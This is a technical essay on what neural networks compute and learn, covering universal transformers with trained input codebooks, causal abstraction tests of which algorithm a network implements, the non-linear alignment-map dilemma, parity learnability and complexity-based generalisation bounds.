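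In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) give a theoretical example in which the input encoding contains the program. They fix the random parameters of an attention-only transformer and vary only the matrix that embeds its inputs. If the transformer is wide enough, then with probability 1 it can reproduce any smaller transformer with the same number of layers and heads, given a suitable choice of that matrix. The matrix "plays the role of a program", and in their explicit construction it encodes the parameters of the transformer being reproduced. They suggest that much of a transformer's expressive power may come from its input representation rather than its learned weights.

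However, their theorem requires large widths. For a target with two layers, eight heads of dimension 8 and 64-dimensional inputs, it guarantees success at a width of 5,248, so it doesn't explain why codebooks of width 64 worked.

### Does training add only programmability?

The strongest point in favour of Lewandowski and colleagues' claim is that they use one fixed codebook for every input. It has only 250 entries, so it can't contain the results for infinitely many starting strings and arbitrarily long runs. Running a different algorithm requires changing only the starting string. The network carries out each step, and the loop repeats the process.

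This rules out a codebook that solves problems in advance, but it leaves open whether the codebook or the network supplies the rules for a single step. A plain table with 1,857 rows, run in the same loop, also gives the correct result for every starting string.

Two controls would help separate these readings. The first is to replace the outputs in the rule table with random symbols and train new codebooks for the same frozen networks. If training succeeded just as quickly at the same width, it would show that a random network with trained codes can hold any table of this size, whether or not the table describes a universal machine. If training failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because a table without patterns also takes more bits to store.

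The other control is to train the codebook on some of the rules and test it on the rest. A codebook that stores each rule separately would get the remaining rules right only by chance. One that captures the rules' common pattern should get most of them right, if every symbol appears in enough of the training rules.

Zhong and Andreas ran a test of this second kind on a different task, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199. Random transformers of width 1,024 with trained input and output vectors typically got every held-out pair right. When only the output vectors were trained, accuracy was 47.9% on the training pairs but 0.4% on the held-out pairs, no better than guessing.

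The successful networks hadn't simply memorised the sums, but their encoding still performed part of the computation. Training had arranged the vectors for the numbers in circles, on which adding a number corresponds to a rotation. These circles play much the same role as the logarithmic scale on a slide rule.

Lewandowski and colleagues report neither control, and we know of no published reply that applies one to their codebooks. Their experiment shows that random networks can follow the rules through a suitable codebook, but not how much of the computation was there before the codebook was trained.

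Whether the network counts as "untrained" also depends on where E ends and M begins. Language models normally represent each token by a vector, and training adjusts these vectors along with other parameters. If we count the codebook as part of the network, part of the network was trained.

Whether training adds expressiveness also depends on whether E and D are fixed in advance. If we may pick a new codebook for each network, Llama and the random networks can all simulate a universal machine, and training can't let them compute anything more. If E and D are fixed, training changes which function the network implements. Llama can look up rules written in its prompt with ordinary tokens. The experiments don't show that a random network can do this, because its codebook was trained for one particular set of rules.

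Schuurmans (2025), in the talk abstract *Language Models and Computation*, says that combining formal and informal computation in one model doesn't change what is computable, but offers new ways to elicit the behaviour one wants. This describes Llama reasonably well, but for the random networks, "programmability" has to include training a codebook as well as searching for a prompt.

### Memory and running cost

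Lewandowski and colleagues say they use no external memory beyond the string the model is processing. But that string can grow without limit, and the window covers only two of its symbols at a time, so an outside program has to store the rest. The program is at least generic, since it only moves the window, appends the output and stops at a designated symbol. Unlike the parser in the 2023 experiment, it doesn't have to interpret the model's replies.

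In the closest published reply we know of concerning this loop, *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue that a fixed transformer's computational power depends on its context manager, the procedure that selects the tokens the model receives at each step. If the manager can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing complete whatever the transformer does. If it repeatedly replaces older text with a short summary, as some coding assistants do, the system has only constant memory. A manager that appends one token per step, like the simpler loop in the 2024 paper, provides memory proportional to the length of the input.

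Universality is therefore a property of the model, the prompt or codebook, and the loop together. The same Llama model may be much less powerful in a different loop. Assuming unlimited memory is no more artificial here than it is for a laptop, whose memory is also finite.

Lewandowski and colleagues also infer that an inherent computational limit can't be the cause of language models' failures at planning or arithmetic. That holds for unlimited runs in the extended loop, but it has little bearing on a model that has to answer within an ordinary context window after a few thousand tokens.

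The simulation is also extremely slow. With the 2024 procedure and a string of 1,000 symbols, one move to the left takes 2,000 calls to the model, and one move to the right takes about 998 million. At a hundred calls per second, one move to the right would take almost four months. U₁₅,₂ needs many moves to simulate one step of another machine. Each call to Llama also includes the system prompt, which is at least 11,000 tokens long if it lists every rule in full.

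The proof assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same pair of symbols. If the hardware or software caused one wrong reply in a million, a single move to the right on that string would contain about a thousand errors.

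## Does matching inputs and outputs show which algorithm a network runs?

Matching inputs and outputs doesn't show which algorithm a network runs. The equation D(M(E(x))) = f(x) depends only on the values of M, so it can't distinguish between networks that compute the same map in different ways. For example, two different procedures can compute the function on four bits that is 1 when the number of ones is even. One checks whether the first two bits are equal and whether the last two are equal, then checks whether those two results are equal. The other compares the first bit with the third and the second with the fourth, then compares the results. On 1010, the first procedure finds two unequal pairs and the second finds two equal pairs, but both return 1, and they agree on the other fifteen inputs too.

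To tell which procedure a network runs, we have to compare its internal steps with those of each candidate. Researchers do this by changing an internal value partway through a run and checking whether the output changes as it would under that procedure. The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea precise.

### Circuits as causal models

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one that computes its value from other variables. Geiger and colleagues use a circuit that follows the first procedure. It consists of XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise:

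B₁ = A₁ XNOR A₂

B₂ = A₃ XNOR A₄

C = B₁ XNOR B₂

An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged. If we set B₂ to 1, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, but C still depends on B₁ and B₂. In an interchange intervention, the constant is the variable's value in a run on another input.

Interchange interventions can distinguish the two procedures. Suppose we run each procedure on 1010 but replace the result of its second comparison with the result from a run on 0000, which is 1 for both procedures. In the circuit, B₁ is 0 and B₂ changes from 0 to 1, so C changes from 1 to 0. In the other procedure, the second comparison already gave 1 on 1010, so the output stays 1.

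### A network that follows the circuit

Geiger and colleagues also describe a small ReLU network that follows the circuit. On inputs of 0 and 1, it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 if the first two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for the last two. The output y is positive only if the inputs differ in exactly one pair, so y = 0 decodes to 1 and y > 0 decodes to 0. The last two weights have to be negative because if they were +0.99, inputs that differ in both pairs would give y = 1.98, which decodes to 0 although the correct answer is 1.

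The circuit is a constructive abstraction of this network. This means that each variable of the circuit has its own group of neurons, with no neuron in more than one group, and a map that reads the variable's value from that group. The group for B₁ is h₁ and h₂, and the group for B₂ is h₃ and h₄. Both maps return 1 if the two numbers in the group are equal. The neurons k₁ to k₄ don't belong to any group. Let τ be the map that reads all the variables at once, and let ω translate interventions on groups of neurons into interventions on variables. The definition requires

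τ(run of the network after i) = run of the circuit after ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω can translate. The table shows the intervention from above, applied to the network.

| Run on 1010 | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | B₁, B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| h₃ and h₄ taken from the run on 0000 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |

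The network's answer changes from 1 to 0, as the circuit predicts.

The match holds only for values that the neurons take on actual inputs. If we set h₁ and h₂ to 5 and ran the network on 0000, the map would give B₁ = 1, because h₁ and h₂ are equal. The circuit would then return 1, but y would be 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which decodes to 0. The definition allows for this by letting the maps be undefined for some values, like the partial decodings described earlier.

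Comparing internal steps shows that the network doesn't follow the other procedure, even though both give the same output for every input. That procedure compares the first and third bits, which are equal in 0000 and different in 1100. Both inputs set all eight hidden neurons to 0, so no map from the hidden neurons can recover the result of the comparison.

A network can still match several algorithms. If we remove B₂ from the circuit and compute C directly from B₁, A₃ and A₄, the network matches this coarser circuit too. If we also remove B₁, no internal steps are left to match, so the network only has to give the same outputs as the circuit for the same inputs. The two versions of Euclid's method that Seiller compares are related in the same way.

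### Steps that are spread over several neurons

Trained networks rarely keep each step in its own neurons. Suppose one neuron holds B₁ + B₂ and another holds B₁ − B₂. Then B₁ is half the sum of the two neurons, and neither neuron alone determines it. To change B₁ from 0 to 1 while B₂ stays at 1, we have to change both neurons, from (1, −1) to (2, 0).

Geiger and colleagues therefore first allow a translation, a bijection that replaces the network's variables with new ones that carry the same information. An algorithm is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the translated network. They propose this as the definition of implementing an algorithm, relative to a class of permitted translations, which might contain only rotations, for example, or all bijections.

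In one example, a translation seems to go too far. In another causal model, D₁ compares A₁ with A₂, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. Defining B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = D₁ XNOR D₂ gives the original circuit back, although no variable in this model compares A₃ with A₄ on its own. Setting B₁ to 1 requires setting D₁ to 1 and changing D₂'s rule to A₃ XNOR A₄, so an intervention on one variable of the circuit changes the rules for two variables of the model.

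The experiment that made translations seem necessary used the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists designed to test abstract reasoning in animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects are identical in both pairs or different in both pairs. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, and so can neural networks that receive each object as a list of numbers. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers looked for the XNOR circuit in such a network, with each A now standing for an object. They found no match when every variable had to have its own neurons, but found one after rotating the space of a hidden layer's values.

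The method, distributed alignment search, finds the rotation by gradient descent. It assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each variable, copies those coordinates from one run into another, and adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers match the circuit's after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of new swaps on which the two agree. Since the rotation is fitted to the circuit, we also need to know how much a more flexible map could fit.

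### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm matches

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a map flexible enough can fit any algorithm for the task. Their alignment map φ is a bijection on the values of each layer, and it doesn't have to be linear or even continuous. The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs:** The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings can.
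- **Injective layers:** No two inputs produce the same values throughout a layer.
- **Output-surjectivity:** For every layer and every answer, some setting of the layer's values makes that answer the clear winner. No actual input has to produce that setting.
- **Enough room:** The network has a coordinate for each variable of the algorithm, in the right order, and at least one spare coordinate in each layer.
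- **Correct answers:** The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network for some φ. The theorem covers interventions whose values come from actual runs, including runs with earlier interventions.

The proof is easiest to follow for an algorithm with one internal variable and a layer with two coordinates. The inputs are countable, so we can number them. Because the layer is injective, we can let φ send the layer's values on input n to the pair (n, n). Each coordinate then identifies the input, so we can read the variable's value from the first coordinate, whatever the variable is.

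Suppose we run the network on input 17 and copy the first coordinate from the run on input 42. This gives the pair (42, 17), which never occurs in an ordinary run, so we can still choose which layer values φ assigns to it. The pair identifies both inputs, so we can work out what the algorithm would answer after this swap. We then choose layer values that make the rest of the network give that answer. Output-surjectivity guarantees that such values exist, and because the network is continuous, there are uncountably many of them. There are only countably many pairs, so each pair can have its own values. For algorithms with more steps, we repeat this layer by layer and use the spare coordinates to carry the earlier variables' values forward.

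So φ contains the algorithm's answer to every swap, much as the decoding D₁ contained the parity table. The network only has to be able to output each answer. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts doesn't prevent this, because φ creates the parts.

The theorem doesn't apply to the small network above, because 0000 and 1100 produce the same hidden values. This also let us rule out the second procedure, since no φ can recover information that the network has discarded.

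### Are network maps injective and surjective?

The theorem's assumptions about layers are easy to confuse with the conditions on E and D in the working definition.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| E is injective | Different problem inputs get different network inputs. |
| D is surjective | Every answer is the reading of some possible output. |
| M is injective | Different network inputs never produce the same output. |
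| M is surjective | Every point of the output space is the output for some network input. |

We choose E and D, whereas the last two rows describe properties of the network itself. An implementation requires neither property. For example, the earlier XOR network is not injective, because it sends both 01 and 10 to 1, and it is not surjective, because it never outputs a number above 1. Conversely, the neuron M(a) = a is both injective and surjective, but it does no computation.

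There is good evidence that transformers meet the injectivity assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a transformer with random parameters is injective up to each layer when the vectors at all token positions are taken together. Nikolaou and colleagues prove the stronger result that the vector at the last position alone identifies the prompt, both before training and after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

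The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues uses the fact that a transformer with smooth activation functions is a real-analytic function of its parameters, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. It follows that, for any two different prompts, either all parameter settings give both prompts the same vector or only a set of volume zero does. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different vectors. Random initialisation therefore gives them different vectors with probability 1, and the paper also shows that gradient descent can't concentrate the parameters on a set of volume zero.

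They also looked for collisions in trained models, counting two vectors as colliding if the distance between them was below 0.000001. They compared 100,000 prompts with each other, making about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. In a second test, they took ten prompts with very similar vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none collided.

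The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with finite precision, which can make collisions unavoidable. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, there are about 2²¹⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 128,000 tokens, which means that many of them must share a vector. This doesn't conflict with the tests, which covered only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. The model's answers also collide far more often than its vectors, because it chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary.

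Surjectivity is a separate question. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study blocks of the form

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x,

where f is any continuous function and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. GPT-style transformers are chains of such blocks. To produce a target output y, we need an x with x = y − f(LN(x)). The normalised vectors lie in a bounded region, so f(LN(x)) is bounded too, and the right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that such an x exists. Every block is therefore surjective, and so is a chain of them. Without the normalisation and the added x, this can fail. Jiang and Haghtalab show that neither softmax attention nor a two-layer ReLU network is surjective for almost all parameters.

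Their result applies when we can choose the input vectors freely. They used this freedom to make GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which can't have been in its training data. Typed prompts can't reach every vector, because there are only countably many of them. But Sutter and colleagues set a layer's values directly in their proof, so surjectivity on vectors is the relevant property.

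It still doesn't guarantee that every token can get the highest score. If a token's output weights are the average of two other tokens' weights, its score is the average of their scores, so it can never be higher than both. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but cite evidence that language models can in practice produce every token in their vocabulary.

### Fitting algorithms to trained and random networks

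A theorem that some φ exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest assigns neurons to variables directly, the second is linear and rotates or reflects the layer, and the third is a reversible neural network, which can apply complicated nonlinear transformations.

The first network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the hierarchical equality task with more than 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the match to the XNOR circuit was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the network has combined the two comparisons by then. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave this evidence about where the comparisons happen. On networks with random parameters, the most flexible maps still reached an intervention accuracy above 80%, compared with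 about 50% for guessing.

All three kinds of map failed on one candidate algorithm, scoring about 50%. This algorithm stored a copy of the first object and computed the answer from it in a single step. Sutter and colleagues found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs, so the network seemed to retain the information about the first object. But in the third layer, inputs with the same results for both comparisons could be as little as 0.0003 apart, while inputs with different results were at least about 0.015 apart. A map would have to magnify tiny differences to recover the object. The reversible network could do this with over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, but not on 1.28 million.

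The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben were in the park. Ben gave the ball to". The candidate algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of all sizes.

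A network that can't do the task can still match an algorithm that does it, because the score measures runs with an intervention. In those runs, φ can make the network give the right answer, even though φ and its inverse cancel out in a run without an intervention and leave the network's usual wrong answers unchanged. This effect of φ also explains how the experiments can succeed when the theorem's fifth assumption fails.

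The training history of the largest model shows the same problem. The model began to learn the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly with the model's performance.

In the most telling experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network ran because they had trained it to keep that algorithm's intermediate results in particular neurons. Let p, q and r each stand for a statement that two objects are equal. The formulas `(p and q) or (q and r)` and `q and (p or r)` always have the same value but different intermediate steps. The table shows the approximate intervention accuracy in the second layer.

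| Algorithm the network was trained to run | Type of map | (p and q) or (q and r) | q and (p or r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | Direct or linear | 100% | 75% |
| q and (p or r) | Direct or linear | 65% | 100% |
| Either | Non-linear | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

The simpler maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, while the non-linear maps fitted both algorithms almost equally well. A high score with a flexible map is therefore weak evidence that a network runs a particular algorithm, and a large gap between two algorithms' scores with a simple map is much better evidence.

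In these experiments, the reversible networks couldn't learn a map for the algorithm that copies the first object, but they usually found a nearly perfect one for the other algorithms. Geiger and colleagues instead stress how hard it was to find the maps that the theorem promises, and note that even reversible networks with many layers couldn't learn them.

### Which maps should count?

One response is to permit only linear maps, as much research on language models already does. One reason for this restriction is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's values, so the network itself can easily use information that a linear map can read. The experiment with the two formulas also supports the restriction.

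However, some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols, storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so that the sequence forms layers like an onion. Linear maps would miss this structure. But Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found an algorithm's variable stored non-linearly.

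Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may overlook an algorithm that the network runs, but if we allow all maps, we will find every algorithm. They lean towards linear maps for the language models they studied, but say they can't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may perform part of the computation.

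Geiger and colleagues respond by accepting the broad definition. They argue that we can use an abstraction under translation, however contrived, to control the network, because for every "what if" question about the algorithm, there is an operation on the network with the predicted effect. They think we could ask little more of a causal explanation if we cared only about one network on one fixed set of inputs. But we nearly always want to predict what a network will do on new inputs or after more training, and a contrived map doesn't help with that. They therefore separate whether a network implements an algorithm from whether this explains its behaviour.

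Suppose a child solves the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying the child follows the XNOR circuit. We should then expect the child to also succeed with arrows that point up or down. Likewise, if a model decides whether a price lies between two numbers, an explanation of how it does so should still hold when the price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would get such variations right.

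An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this test. Their main experiments with Pythia used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names. When they used separate sets of names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the random model, even a non-linear one. For the trained model, non-linear maps still reached 100%, and linear maps did reasonably well. The earlier map for the random model had apparently relied on the particular names.

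But in the experiment with the two formulas, the non-linear maps fitted the wrong algorithm even on inputs they hadn't seen in training, so generalising to new inputs of the same kind isn't enough to show which algorithm a network runs. The experiment with new names distinguished a trained model from a random one, but it involved only one algorithm, so we don't know whether new kinds of input would also separate two algorithms for the same task.

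Another option is to require the algorithm to be much shorter than the network. This excludes the algorithm that consists of the network's own neurons' rules, which every network implements and which explains nothing. The theorem still applies, though, because the two procedures for four bits are equally short, and so are the two formulas. The theorem's construction puts the extra information into φ, so the length of φ has to count as well.

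A non-linear map can take much longer to describe than a rotation. The network for the hierarchical equality task has about 830 parameters, and a rotation of one of its layers has 120 free parameters. A non-linear map built as a reversible network of the size that Sutter and colleagues used would have about 5,600 parameters in the usual design, nearly seven times as many as the network it is used to explain.

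Researchers had the same difficulty with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal values. A large enough probe can learn the property on its own instead of finding it in the network. Sutter and colleagues list remedies that include testing how well a probe can memorise random labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring its description length. No remedy became the accepted solution, and Sutter and colleagues expect the trade-off between accuracy and complexity to be just as hard to settle for alignment maps.

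## What does a capacity result say about networks that training produces?

A capacity result can show that training will never produce a network that implements f, but it can't show that training will produce one. Training sets the parameters of a network within a class, so if no setting in that class implements f through the permitted encodings and decodings, training can't find one, whatever the data and however long it runs. If some setting does implement f, training may still end at one that doesn't.

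An impossibility theorem holds however a network is trained, but only for the exact task and type of model it covers. A single step neuron can't compute XOR, but one that computes OR still gives the correct XOR output on three of the four inputs. Likewise, the circuit limits on transformers of fixed depth don't rule out parity for strings of one fixed length, or for a model that writes intermediate tokens.

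If a trained network implements f, then its class has the capacity to implement f, but that capacity doesn't imply that training will produce such a network. In the addition contest, for example, the smallest hand-set network has far fewer parameters than the smallest trained one.

A capacity result establishes that a suitable θ exists, but a claim about learning must concern the θ that a particular training procedure returns. Let T(S, r) be the parameters that a training procedure T returns for a sample S of examples and random choices r, such as the initial parameters. A typical claim about learning is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over S and r, the network with parameters T(S, r) is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs. The claim therefore has to specify T, the source of the examples, and the encoding E, through which T receives every example.

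### Parity is easy to express and hard to learn

Researchers have hand-built transformers that compute parity, so lack of capacity doesn't explain why transformers struggle to learn it. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, oscillates strongly around some key parameters.

For example, suppose attention computes the share of ones in a string of 100 bits, and the next layer multiplies this share by a weight w and applies a zigzag function that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. With w = 100, the network gives the correct parity of every string. On a string of 100 ones, the output rises from 0 to 1 as w goes from 100 to 101, and falls back to 0 at 102. On a string with 50 ones, the output doesn't reach 1 until w = 102. As w changes, the output therefore moves between right and wrong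 at different rates on different strings, and at w = 60 the slope of the loss gives little indication of where the solution is.

Some constructions can't serve as a target for training. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points out that some of their design choices don't work with standard gradient methods. For example, a small change in the scores usually doesn't change which position hard attention chooses, so the gradient is zero. The paper also notes that nobody knows whether a single-layer transformer can compute parity.

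Learning is harder still if the label is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. With squared error, the gradient depends on the target only through the target's correlation with the derivative of the network's output. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n bits, and the parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so the squares of all the parities' correlations with the derivative add up to at most the derivative's mean square. For 100 bits, a typical correlation is therefore at most about 10⁻¹⁵ of the derivative's size, and any noise in the gradient will hide it. If only 3 of 30 bits matter, there are only 4,060 candidates, and a typical correlation can be as large as 1/64 of the derivative's size.

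*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) states the general result that gradient descent can't learn the class of parities in polynomially many steps. It also shows that the obstacle needn't be a bad local minimum. In a tree tensor network, which combines its inputs in pairs, n − 1 copies of a small XOR table compute the parity of n bits exactly, and the loss has no spurious minima of a certain kind. But from one "halfway" point, every downhill path has order at least n/2, meaning roughly that the loss falls no faster than the (n/2)th power of the distance moved. For 40 bits, a step of length 0.1 would lower the loss by about 10⁻²⁰.

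Another obstacle concerns a function's sensitivity at a string, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Parity has sensitivity n at every string of length n, and FIRST, which returns the first bit, has sensitivity 1 at every string. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many strings of sensitivity zero. It concludes that training can't find functions that have no such strings, including parity and FIRST. In its experiments, the sensitivities of trained transformers were also heavily skewed towards zero. A short program can compute FIRST, so this kind of difficulty has little to do with program length.

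Experiments from October 2026 show that the rest of the data matters too. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with multilayer perceptrons (plain layered networks without attention) on noisy versions of the task in which k bits determine the label. Transformers did very well with noisy data, but when the data also contained a shortcut, they often failed to minimise the loss on some highly complex features. The paper suggests, but does not test, that attention finds the relevant bits quickly only if the gradient's signal is strong compared with its noise, and that more diverse data weaken the signal.

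A different training procedure can change the result. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that transformers learn functions of a few bits, including parity, when fine-tuned either with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, or on supervised examples. In its analysis of parity, the transformer multiplies two earlier values at each step. Multiplying bits written as +1 and −1 computes their XOR, so training only has to find the right pair at each step.

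### Choosing the network with the shortest description

If a class can implement every finite function, then for any sample it contains networks that fit all the examples and are wrong on every other input. A theorem about learning therefore needs a reason for the learner to prefer some of the networks that fit over others. Three recent results rely on a preference for short descriptions or a similar preference.

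*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* compiles programs in a small language into ReLU networks. Each variable has its own coordinate, so the encoding E puts the input number into one coordinate and fixed starting values into the others, and the decoding D reads the answer from a single output. A loop becomes a block of layers repeated B + 1 times, where B is the largest value any variable can take. An extra variable cancels the block's effect once the loop has finished.

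The paper describes a network by a string that lists its weights and biases. The string can use a symbol for repetition, so repeating a block a million times adds little to the length. A program with L statements and V variables gives a network whose description length is at most proportional to L³V² log B.

The learner chooses the network with the shortest description among all those that fit the sample. Two networks that disagree on a share ε of the inputs agree on n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The number of networks with short descriptions is limited, so with enough examples, every one of them that fits the sample is probably close to the program on new inputs as well. This takes a number of examples proportional to

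(L³V² ln B + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The paper's main example is a program that tests whether a number up to N is prime. It has 11 statements and 9 variables, and B is N². About one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" has an error rate of only about 1/ln N. According to the paper, far more than (ln N)² examples are enough to do better. For numbers of up to 100 digits, (ln N)² is about 53,000, but the factor L³V² raises the requirement to about 11 billion, times an unspecified constant. 11 billion is still a tiny share of the 10¹⁰⁰ numbers in that range.

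The compiled network would be far larger than a lookup network, though. The program has three nested loops, so for numbers up to 1,000 the compiled network would contain more than 10¹⁸ copies of the innermost block, while a lookup network needs about a thousand neurons. The guarantee also depends on E. If E included a bit for whether the number is prime, the shortest network would probably just copy that bit.

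The learner in this theorem searches exhaustively through descriptions. The paper says that the theorem offers no practical way to find the shortest network and doesn't apply to gradient-based training. The paper also leaves open how closely the shortest network follows the original program, so the guarantee covers only the function the network computes, not the algorithm it uses.

### Small weights and short programs

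Developers usually train networks with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, relates small weights to short programs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f on a fixed universal machine. Musat considers looped transformers whose weights are multiples of a fixed number δ, and proves that

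smallest ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

Here ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the pth powers of the weights' absolute values, with p at least 1. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. Every non-zero weight adds at least δᵖ to the norm, so a network with a small norm has few non-zero weights. A program can describe a network with k non-zero weights by listing their positions, which takes about log₂ k bits per weight. A network can store a program in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in a large matrix, copy the program into its context and run it on a simulated universal machine. A pattern with k non-zero entries can hold about k log₂ k bits.

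For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the convergence is slow. With the matrix size Musat uses in the proof, storing a million bits takes about 375,000 non-zero weights, although a larger matrix would need fewer.

The vectors that encode the input symbols are part of θ, so a codebook that did some of the computation would add to the norm. In the experiments with random networks and trained codebooks, by contrast, the codebook could be as complicated as training made it. The proof also encodes bit strings injectively as strings over the network's alphabet, but it uses the same code for every bit string.

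The learner here always finds the global minimum of the training loss plus a suitable penalty on the norm. No program can do this in every case, because such a program could estimate Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Musat states that the main results concern only global optima, not the course of training.

One of Musat's bounds applies to a trained network if it belongs to this class, fits n independent examples and halts on every input. The network's error on new examples is then probably below a number that depends on its own norm. For a network with a million non-zero weights, all of them 1 or −1, the leading term of this bound is about 20 million divided by n. Bringing the bound below 1% would therefore take at least 2 billion examples.

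### Averaging over all parameter settings

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, assumes a Bayesian learner, which never settles on one θ. It starts with a uniform distribution over a box of parameter settings, gives more weight to those that predicted earlier labels well, and averages their predictions. For yes-or-no labels, its total expected error over N examples, measured in bits, is at most

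C + Nε + the total error of w*.

Here w* is any setting in the box, and C is −log₂ of the fraction of the box in which the network's log-probabilities match those at w* to within ε on every possible input.

For example, if w and b in the step neuron h(wx + b) each range from −1 to 1, each of the two constant functions takes up 3/8 of the parameter box, while "copy the bit" and "flip the bit" take up 1/8 each. With ε = 0, C is about 1.4 bits for each constant and 3 bits for each of the other two functions. The learner therefore starts with more probability on each constant than on either of the others, although its distribution over parameters is uniform.

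This bound also covers new kinds of input because, unlike the guarantee for shortest descriptions, it doesn't require the examples to be independent draws from one source. However, only settings that agree with w* on all inputs count towards C, which can make C large. Changing the input encoding can change how much of the box each function takes up, and therefore C.

The bound doesn't involve programs, but Bushnaq conjectures that for suitable architectures, C is at most the length of the shortest good program plus a constant for simulating a universal machine. Some of the parameters would run the simulation and others would store the program. A shorter program leaves more parameters free to take any value, so the parameter settings that implement it fill a larger share of the box.

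The factor multiplying the program's length in the bound depends on how efficiently the weights store the program. Bushnaq wants this factor to be 1, as it is when one universal machine simulates another. This is difficult because unused parameters mustn't disturb the computation, whatever their values, and Bushnaq's constructions so far give factors above 1. In the discussion of *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch by Bushnaq, the factor grows with the network's width and with the number of bits per parameter. At a width of 1,000, each bit of program adds more than 2,000 bits to the bound.

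A commenter there objects that program length usually enters such bounds only because somebody chooses a starting distribution that favours short programs. Bushnaq replies that a uniform distribution over the weights of a recurrent network already favours short programs, because unused weights act like unused program bits. They eventually agree that the argument would give an upper bound rather than an equality, since a network may have simpler ways to predict the data than simulating a universal machine.

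Musat's paper shows that if we draw the weights of ever larger looped transformers independently from one distribution, either small norms become vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks ever output anything. Random weights therefore needn't behave like random short programs, even in an architecture where small weights correspond to short programs. This result doesn't refute the conjecture, which is about networks of a fixed size.

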